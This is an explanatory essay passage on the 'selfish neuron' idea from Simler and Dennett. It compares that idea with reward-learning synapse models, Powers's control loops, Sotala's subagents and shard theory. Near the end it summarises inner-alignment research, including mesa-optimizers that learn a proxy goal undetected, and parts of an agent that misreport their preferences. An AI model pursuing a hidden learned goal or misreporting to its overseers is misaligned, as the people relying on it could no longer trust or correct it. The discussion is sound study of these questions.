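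Makin and Krakauer's explanation still gives Dennett's view some support. They suggest that cortex without its normal input may amplify the weak inputs it still has, which keeps its overall activity stable. Neuroscientists call this homeostatic plasticity, and it looks a bit like a neuron seeking work. Dennett wrote in 2008 that neurons "vie to stay active". But a thermostat also compensates for an open window without being selfish. Homeostatic plasticity is close to the load-balancing that a reader proposed in *Dennett on the selfish neuron, etc*, and it explains the experiments at least as well as selfishness does.

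### Seung's hedonistic synapses

Dennett took the idea of the selfish neuron from Sebastian Seung, whose published model is about synapses, the junctions between neurons. A synapse that receives a signal releases its chemical messenger only some of the time. In *Learning in Spiking Neural Networks by Reinforcement of Stochastic Synaptic Transmission* (2003), Seung suggested that the brain uses this unreliability to learn, much as evolution uses mutations. His synapses are "hedonistic" because they tend to repeat whatever they did just before a reward, whether that was releasing the messenger or failing to release it. A. Harry Klopf proposed a similar idea, the "hedonistic neuron", in 1982, according to *Training spiking neural networks using reinforcement learning* (2020).

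Senn and Pfister (2014), in *Reinforcement learning in cortical networks*, give the rule for a single step:

Δw = η R (r − p) x

Here w is the strength of the synapse and Δw is the change in it. The learning rate η sets how large the changes are, and R is the reward, which is +1 or −1. If a signal arrives, x is 1. r is then 1 if the synapse releases its messenger and 0 if it fails. The probability of release, p, depends on the strength through p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)).

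Suppose a synapse releases one time in five, so that p = 0.2 and w is about −1.39, with η = 0.5. If a signal arrives, the synapse releases, and the network gets a reward, w changes by 0.5 × 1 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.4, which raises the probability of release to about 0.27. If the synapse fails to release and the network still gets the reward, w changes by 0.5 × 1 × (0 − 0.2) = −0.1, and the probability drops to about 0.18.

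Now suppose the reward comes whether or not the synapse releases. The synapse releases a fifth of the time and fails the rest, so the average change is 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0, and the synapse learns nothing on average. If instead the network gets +1 when the synapse releases and −1 when it fails, the average change is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.16, and the synapse releases more and more often.

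Such a synapse isn't selfish in Dennett's sense. Every synapse in the network receives the same reward, R, so none can gain at another's expense or do well while the network does badly. Dennett's neurons, by contrast, try to maximize their own intake of dopamine and other "currencies of reward", which they use to gain influence. To make the synapses in Seung's model selfish, one would have to give each its own reward that it could increase at its neighbors' expense.

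The shared reward also makes learning slow, because a single release usually has little to do with whether the whole network succeeds. Senn and Pfister describe more efficient rules that use the firing of a neuron or of a whole population but keep the common reward. *Noise-based reward-modulated learning* (2025) also keeps it, and has each connection store a trace of its recent activity. When a reward arrives, the rule compares it with the recent average and adjusts each connection according to its trace. It is less certain that real brains broadcast such a signal. *Hebbian Synaptic Modifications in Spiking Neurons that Learn* (2019) calls the evidence limited, while the Kempner Institute's *ANN-like Synapses in the Brain Mediate Online Reinforcement Learning* describes a circuit wired so that one global error signal could be enough.

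### Neurons with rewards of their own

*Giving Up Control: Neurons as Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Ott, 2020) comes closer to Dennett. Each simulated neuron is a separate learner that decides whether to fire. All the neurons share a reward when the network balances a pole on a moving cart, but each can also earn its own rewards for firing, for predicting which neuron will fire next, and for helping to keep the number of active neurons near a target. A neuron is penalized if it is always active or always silent. These goals can conflict, since a neuron that fires constantly earns the reward for firing but reduces others.

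Networks with two or five layers never learned the task from the shared reward alone within the limit of 20,000 trials. After adding all the local rewards, they needed on average 1,910 and 4,824 trials, respectively. This shows that units with partly private goals can cooperate, and that they can do so on an ordinary computer. A reader of *If brains are computers what kind of computers are they* (2013) had similarly argued against Dennett that one can build competing agents in software.

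But the experiment doesn't show that competition caused the improvement. Ott switched on all the local rewards together, and they also gave each neuron much more feedback. He chose those rewards to make the network work. None of his neurons starve or die, so the experiment leaves out the need that is supposed to make real neurons selfish.

A neuron could also have a goal without being selfish. In 2024, Jason Moore, Dmitri Chklovskii and colleagues modeled the neuron as a controller that uses its output to steer the activity around it toward a desired state, and learns from the signals that come back. A commenter in the LessWrong thread guessed something similar in 2013. He thought neurons try to predict their own input from their output, and that a neuron that succeeds has gained some control over its neighbors. Another reader doubted that a cell could do so much computing. The controller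 model makes the guess more credible, but the desired state could just as well be one that serves the brain.

### Can a neuron's interest run against the brain's?

The most direct objection to this claim, from the same thread, is that nothing in the passage from Dennett shows a neuron helping itself at the brain's expense. Both of his examples show adaptation that is useful, or at least harmless. Dennett wrote in 2008 that neurons are "still good team players", unlike cancer cells, and that they don't try to multiply. Conscious Entities argues that Dennett has confused two things a neuron does, living as a cell and sending signals. If neurons went feral, they would grow uncontrollably, and the result would be cancer rather than consciousness.

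Another objection is about how neurons could have become selfish. One reader pointed out that biologists can safely talk about what genes "want" because natural selection removes the genes that fail to spread, and wondered what would do the same for neurons. A possible answer was that many neurons die young, so the survivors may be those best at surviving. Others replied that neurons do vary, but one lifetime allows too little selection to achieve much. One of them thought synapses and memes were better candidates, since both undergo far more selection.

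A stronger reason to doubt that selection within one brain could do this is that surviving neurons don't have offspring. Natural selection builds clever strategies by copying the winners over many generations, but the mass death of young neurons happens roughly once, and no later generation inherits the survivors' strategies. Dennett's genetic switch avoids this difficulty, because the neurons would recover strategies that their free-living ancestors had already evolved. But selection among whole animals would tend to remove such a switch unless it helped the animal. The competition that remains should therefore mostly benefit the brain, though it could still go wrong in particular cases.

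The blindfold study contains a possible case. After the first day or two in the dark, most of the blindfolded volunteers began to see vivid images of people and objects that weren't there. According to the group's earlier measurements, this was also when the visual cortex was most excitable. If neurons that lose their input become easier to excite, they may keep themselves active even when this makes the person see things that don't exist. This is a more promising way for Simler to explain visions in terms of neurons than anything he took from Dennett. But it requires only a rule that normally keeps activity stable, and the visions didn't become established as his agents are supposed to. Merabet and colleagues report that the visions generally subsided during the study.

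## How does the essay relate to subagents, control hierarchies and inner alignment?

A mind could contain parts with conflicting goals even if none of its neurons were selfish. Writers on LessWrong and AI safety researchers have developed this idea at length, usually calling the parts subagents. Much of their work resembles Simler's essay, but there is little sign that any of it drew on it.

### Who cites Simler?

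Mike Travers thanked Simler in *Morality for Exploded Minds* (2013), a Ribbonfarm post that came out a week after the essay but doesn't mention it. Steven Byrnes recommends Simler's and Alexander's responses to Jaynes in a footnote to his criticism of Jaynes, but the footnote has nothing to do with neurons. Conor White-Sullivan, who founded the note-taking company Roam Research, called the Melting Asphalt essay the best materialist explanation of addiction as demonic possession on Twitter in 2021.

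Another possible link is a list of sources on tulpas. Vulture (2014), in *Tulpa References/Discussion*, credits "this blogger" with interesting ideas about the neurological basis of tulpas, based on Jaynes's book. That fits Simler, whose essay was three weeks old at the time, but Vulture gives no name. (The list also mentions an amateur experiment which suggested that a tulpa doesn't help its host solve problems faster. This is a small point against the idea that tulpas have neurons of their own.)

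Searches found no posts on subagents or inner alignment that cite the essay, though some may exist. Even the LessWrong thread *Dennett on the selfish neuron, etc* quotes Dennett directly and doesn't mention Simler. Such posts most likely resemble the essay because everyone had been reading Minsky and Dennett.

### Conflict without selfish parts

William Powers, an engineer who turned to psychology, proposed an explanation of inner conflict forty years before Simler. In *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973), he argued that the brain consists of control loops. Each loop works like a thermostat, comparing what it senses with a target and acting to reduce the difference. The loops form a control hierarchy, in which higher loops set the targets of lower ones.

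Scott Alexander's review of the book, published in Slate Star Codex on 6 March 2017, doesn't mention Simler. It explains the hierarchy with an example from driving. A driver keeps a steady distance from the car in front by speeding up and slowing down with it. On an icy road, a higher loop that controls the risk of an accident sets a longer distance, and the lower loop maintains it. Loops further down control the tension of the muscles that work the accelerator.

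Powers, Abbott and colleagues (2022) say in *Perceptual Control Theory*, a summary first posted in 2011, that the need for a hierarchy became obvious once people recognized the spinal reflexes as control loops. A reflex resists any change in muscle length, so it ought to resist voluntary movement too. The brain gets around this by changing the reflex's target, and the reflex itself then moves the limb. This is simpler than switching the reflex off before every movement.

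The mathematics of a single loop is simple. Let p be the quantity that the loop controls, r its target, and d a disturbance from outside. The gain, g, is how strongly the loop responds to an error. The loop's output is g(r − p), and p is the sum of this output and the disturbance:

p = g(r − p) + d, which gives p = (gr + d) / (1 + g)

If g = 100, r = 10 and d = 5, p settles at 1005/101, or about 9.95, and the loop pushes with a force of about 5. If the disturbance d changes to −20, the loop pushes with a force of about 30 and p falls only to about 9.7. Without the loop, p would have fallen from 5 to −20.

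Now suppose that two loops try to control the same quantity. Alexander imagines a communist who is also a family man. His communism sets a low target for greed, but his family values set a high one, because he has to earn enough to provide for his children. Give the second loop the same gain as the first and a target of 0:

p = 100(10 − p) + 100(0 − p) + 5, which gives 201p = 1005

So p settles at 5, halfway between the targets. One loop pushes with +500 and the other with −500, a hundred times the force that one loop needed alone, and neither brings p to its target. Better loops make this conflict worse. With a gain of 1,000 each, p still settles at 5, but the loops push with +5,000 and −5,000. New Savanna's *Powers on Conflict in Control Systems* (2013) quotes Powers making this point, and compares the loops to two people pushing on opposite sides of a swinging door.

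The pair also behaves as if it had a target of its own. If the disturbance grows by 100, p rises by only about half a unit, so an observer would conclude that the system is trying to stay near 5. Powers and colleagues call such a target a "virtual reference signal". By Simler's definition, the pair should count as an agent, although its apparent goal belongs to neither of its parts.

Real muscles and brains can push only so hard, which makes the conflict more damaging. Suppose neither loop can push harder than 300. When p is between 3 and 7, both loops push at full strength and cancel out, so p equals the disturbance, as it would without any loops. This helps explain Powers's claim that conflict disables parts of the brain "as if they had been cut out with a knife".

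The loops can conflict without being selfish. They don't compete for supplies, and neither would wither if it lost. They may even serve the same purpose. Powers and colleagues describe someone who wants to be a good person and so tries to be both firm and accommodating, but these aims conflict whenever the person has to choose what to do. Their therapy, the Method of Levels, shifts the patient's attention from the conflict to the higher goals behind it, whereas an exorcist deals with the troublesome agent directly.

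The smoker in Simler's essay who wants to quit but lights up anyway could have the same kind of conflict, between a loop that controls nicotine and one that controls health. But a plain loop doesn't explain why the smoker's inner addict craves "ever larger doses", since a thermostat doesn't raise its own setting. Powers calls his theory of how loops change reorganization. In Powers's theory, when something vital such as body temperature or food intake stays off target, the brain's connections change at random until the problem goes away. New loops therefore come from a lasting lack of something, while Simler's agents form around a pleasure. Powers's account fits withdrawal, but Simler's is a better fit for the first cigarette, because a new smoker doesn't yet lack nicotine.

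### Can anyone tell what a loop controls?

To test whether an animal controls some quantity, Powers proposed disturbing that quantity and seeing whether the animal cancels out the disturbance. Powers and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers played the sound of rushing water through a loudspeaker, and beavers piled mud on the speaker. In another experiment, rats had to press a lever for all their food. They ate 20 to 25 grams a day whether a gram took 20 presses or 1,000. If food simply reinforced pressing, the rats should have pressed less when each press produced less food.

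Alexander finds the theory most convincing for muscles. He also likes its explanation of tremors as loops that repeatedly overshoot their targets, the way a thermostat lets a room get slightly too warm and then slightly too cold. But he is very skeptical about the highest levels, where a loop is supposed to control something like honesty or communism. Suppose someone takes away Lenin's pen and paper. If Lenin finds another way to promote communism, that fits the theory. If he becomes a rock star instead, a defender can still defend the theory by saying that he was controlling his social status all along. Alexander is also not persuaded that conflict between high-level loops causes all neurosis.

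The same objection applies to Simler's agents, because one can always explain a surprising action by adding another agent. Nicotine addiction is an easier case because nicotine can be measured in the blood. Smokers who switch to low-nicotine cigarettes tend to inhale more deeply or smoke more of them, which partly makes up for the difference. This is good evidence that something in the smoker keeps nicotine near a certain level, though it is no evidence about what the neurons gain from it.

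Alexander later became more interested in Powers. In Slate Star Codex's *Predictive Processing And Perceptual Control*, he recognizes Powers's model in a newer theory of the brain, in which people move to bring about the sensations their brains expect.

### Sotala's subagents

In January 2019, Kaj Sotala, whose explanation of tulpas came up earlier, began a series on minds made of many parts. In *Sequence on non-agent and multiagent models of mind*, Sotala (2019) calls our usual view of a person, as an agent who acts on beliefs to achieve goals, a leaky abstraction. This is a programmers' term for a simplification that usually lets people ignore a system's details, but fails when those details affect what the system does. He thinks many of LessWrong's foundational posts go wrong because they assume that humans are agents.

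Sotala acknowledges that the idea wasn't new and refers to Alexander's 2011 series about a blue-minimizing robot. The robot has a camera and a laser, and it fires at any part of the scene that is blue enough. Anyone watching it would say it wants to get rid of blue things. But it would keep firing at a blue hologram forever, while a machine that really wanted less blue in the world would destroy the projector.

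Sotala and Simler both treat agency as a useful description, but they differ on what to do when that description fails. Simler looks for smaller and smaller agents inside the person until he reaches the neuron. But the robot has no smaller agents inside it, and its threshold for blue and instruction to fire explain everything it does. Sotala leaves both possibilities open, which is why his title includes "non-agent" as well as "multiagent".

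Sotala's series, *Multiagent Models of Mind*, has since grown to 22 posts. In it, he describes the brain as a set of subsystems that communicate partly through a global workspace. According to global workspace theory, we become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it to many subsystems at once. Sotala's subagents have different goals and "no straightforward hierarchy", much like Simler's heterarchy. But he starts from a robot that has to avoid disasters rather than from neurons. He gives the robot subsystems that watch for warning signs and intervene, and ends up with something close to the parts in Internal Family Systems.

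In Sotala's theory, a troublesome subagent is usually trying to protect the person, perhaps from a danger that passed long ago, while Simler's inner addict serves its own interests. The two theories therefore suggest different ways to break a bad habit. If Sotala is right, the habit should weaken when the person becomes convinced that the danger is over, even if the habit still brings some reward, whereas Simler's theory implies that it should weaken only when the person stops rewarding it.

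Sotala also takes up a problem that Simler mostly passes over, which is how a group of subagents can act consistently. In *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans*, he roughly defines a coherent agent as one that switches to a better strategy for reaching its goals when it becomes aware of one. He points out that many ways of combining preferences don't produce a consistent order. Majority voting is the classic example. Suppose three subagents rank three ways to spend an evening:

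| Subagent | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | work | rest | party |
| B | rest | party | work |
| C | party | work | rest |

Two of the three subagents prefer work to rest, two prefer rest to a party, and two prefer a party to work. A person who let them vote on one pair of options at a time could keep switching plans all evening, even though each subagent's preferences are consistent.

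Simler's answer would presumably be that the self speaks for whichever faction is strongest. That explains what a person does on a given evening, but not why people keep promises after a different faction has taken over. Travers explains this better in Ribbonfarm. Employers, friends and the state expect people to make and keep commitments, which forces them to maintain an identity that connects their present and future selves. If he is right, some of the unity of the self comes from outside the brain, which fits Simler's view that the self is largely a matter of public relations.

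### Mesa-optimizers and inner alignment

In the comments on Alexander's Slate Star Codex review, one reader pointed out that anything a control system can do, a reinforcement learner can do too. Another replied that a control loop can be built to keep an unlabeled gauge near the middle from the start, while a learner will do this only after it has let the gauge stray and been penalized. The learner has to learn its goals from experience and may learn the wrong ones.

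AI safety researchers call this the problem of inner alignment. Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term in *Risks from Learned Optimization* in 2019. When engineers train a neural network, training searches for a network that scores well on some objective. That network may itself search, for example by comparing plans and choosing the one that best serves a goal. The paper calls such a network a mesa-optimizer. Inner alignment is the problem of making its goal match the objective it was trained on. If the exit was green in every maze during training, a network could learn to look for green things instead of exits, and nobody would notice until it was put in a maze with a red exit. Evolution is the usual comparison. It selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans use contraception.

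Hubinger and colleagues use "mesa-optimizer" to mean a whole trained network, insofar as it carries out a search, and they warn that the word doesn't mean a subagent. The nearest equivalent in Simler's essay would therefore be the whole person rather than the inner addict. The explanations also differ, since Simler thinks a large agent gets its agency from the small ones inside it, whereas a mesa-optimizer gets its goal from a training process outside it.

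Adam Scholl connected inner alignment with addiction in a 2020 LessWrong post, which discussed an experiment published in 2018 by Jane Wang, Matthew Botvinick and colleagues at DeepMind. The researchers trained a network with a memory to choose between two options that, like slot machines, paid off with different probabilities. The probabilities changed from one round to the next, and the network received its last choice and the resulting reward as inputs. After training the network, the researchers fixed all its weights so it could no longer learn in the usual way. It still tried both options in each new round and then settled on the better one, because it had learned how to learn through changes in its activity. The researchers suggested that dopamine trains the brain's prefrontal cortex to become a fast learner in a similar way.

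Scholl saw a possible inner alignment problem because a training process had produced a second learning process that nobody had designed. He suggested that addiction may be a case where the two kinds of process diverge in the brain. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, objected that the result followed from basic reinforcement learning theory. If the payoffs vary and the network can remember past outcomes, the best policy is to adjust to them, so successful training should produce a network that does this.

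Shah is right that the result shouldn't surprise anyone, but an unsurprising process can still go wrong. The bigger problem for Scholl's suggestion is that nothing went wrong in the experiment, because the network's own learning was directed at the same reward that the researchers had trained it on.

Whether addiction is an inner alignment failure depends on which part of the brain does the training. In *Inner alignment in the brain*, Byrnes separates the neocortex, which he thinks runs a fairly uniform learning algorithm, from the older subcortex, which has to steer it. Nicotine acts directly on the reward system, so a cortex that learns to seek cigarettes is learning exactly what it is being trained to do. The fault is in the reward signal, which no longer tracks what is good for survival. The smoker who resolves to quit is then the better example of inner misalignment, because that plan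 goes against the training. Simler, by contrast, sees the addiction as the intruder. Scholl's suggestion works better for addicts who still crave a drug they have stopped enjoying, because their craving persists without the reward that created it.

### When the parts want something else

The closest counterpart to Simler's nicotine agent is probably the shard theory of human values, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed on LessWrong in 2022. When a baby happens to get juice, the reward strengthens whatever thoughts led to it. With repetition, these become a "shard" that influences the baby's decisions whenever juice seems within reach. Shards can bargain and conflict, as Simler's agents do, and ordinary reward learning is enough to form them.

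*Selection processes for subagents* examines which kinds of training might favor networks made of several agents. It covers only training processes that aren't agents themselves, so it excludes subagents that a mesa-optimizer creates to delegate work to. This is close to Simler's question of why agents grow so readily in the brain, but the paper's explanation is based on the selection process rather than the material the agents grow from.

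Selfishness does matter in one respect, because a selfish part may misreport what it wants. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, has been working on a theory of agents as coalitions of smaller agents, which he set out in 2025. A natural way to combine the parts' preferences is to add them up, but this gives each part a reason to exaggerate. Suppose one part values staying home at 3 and another values going out at 5. The person should go out, but if the first part reports a 10, the person stays home. Ngo therefore thinks a coalition needs rules that make honesty each part's best strategy. Powers's loops don't have this problem, since a loop pushes in proportion to its error and can't misreport its target to get its way. Only a part that models the others and puts its own goal first would lie. If the brain has any parts like that, Simler's political language of factions and bargaining would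 describe them better than control theory does.

The whole can also exploit its parts. Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, argued in 2024 that the field lacks a formal way to describe agents on two levels at once, such as a company and its employees, when both levels have goals and either can exploit the other. The conscience, as Simler describes it, is an example, because it serves society and may or may not benefit the child who has it.
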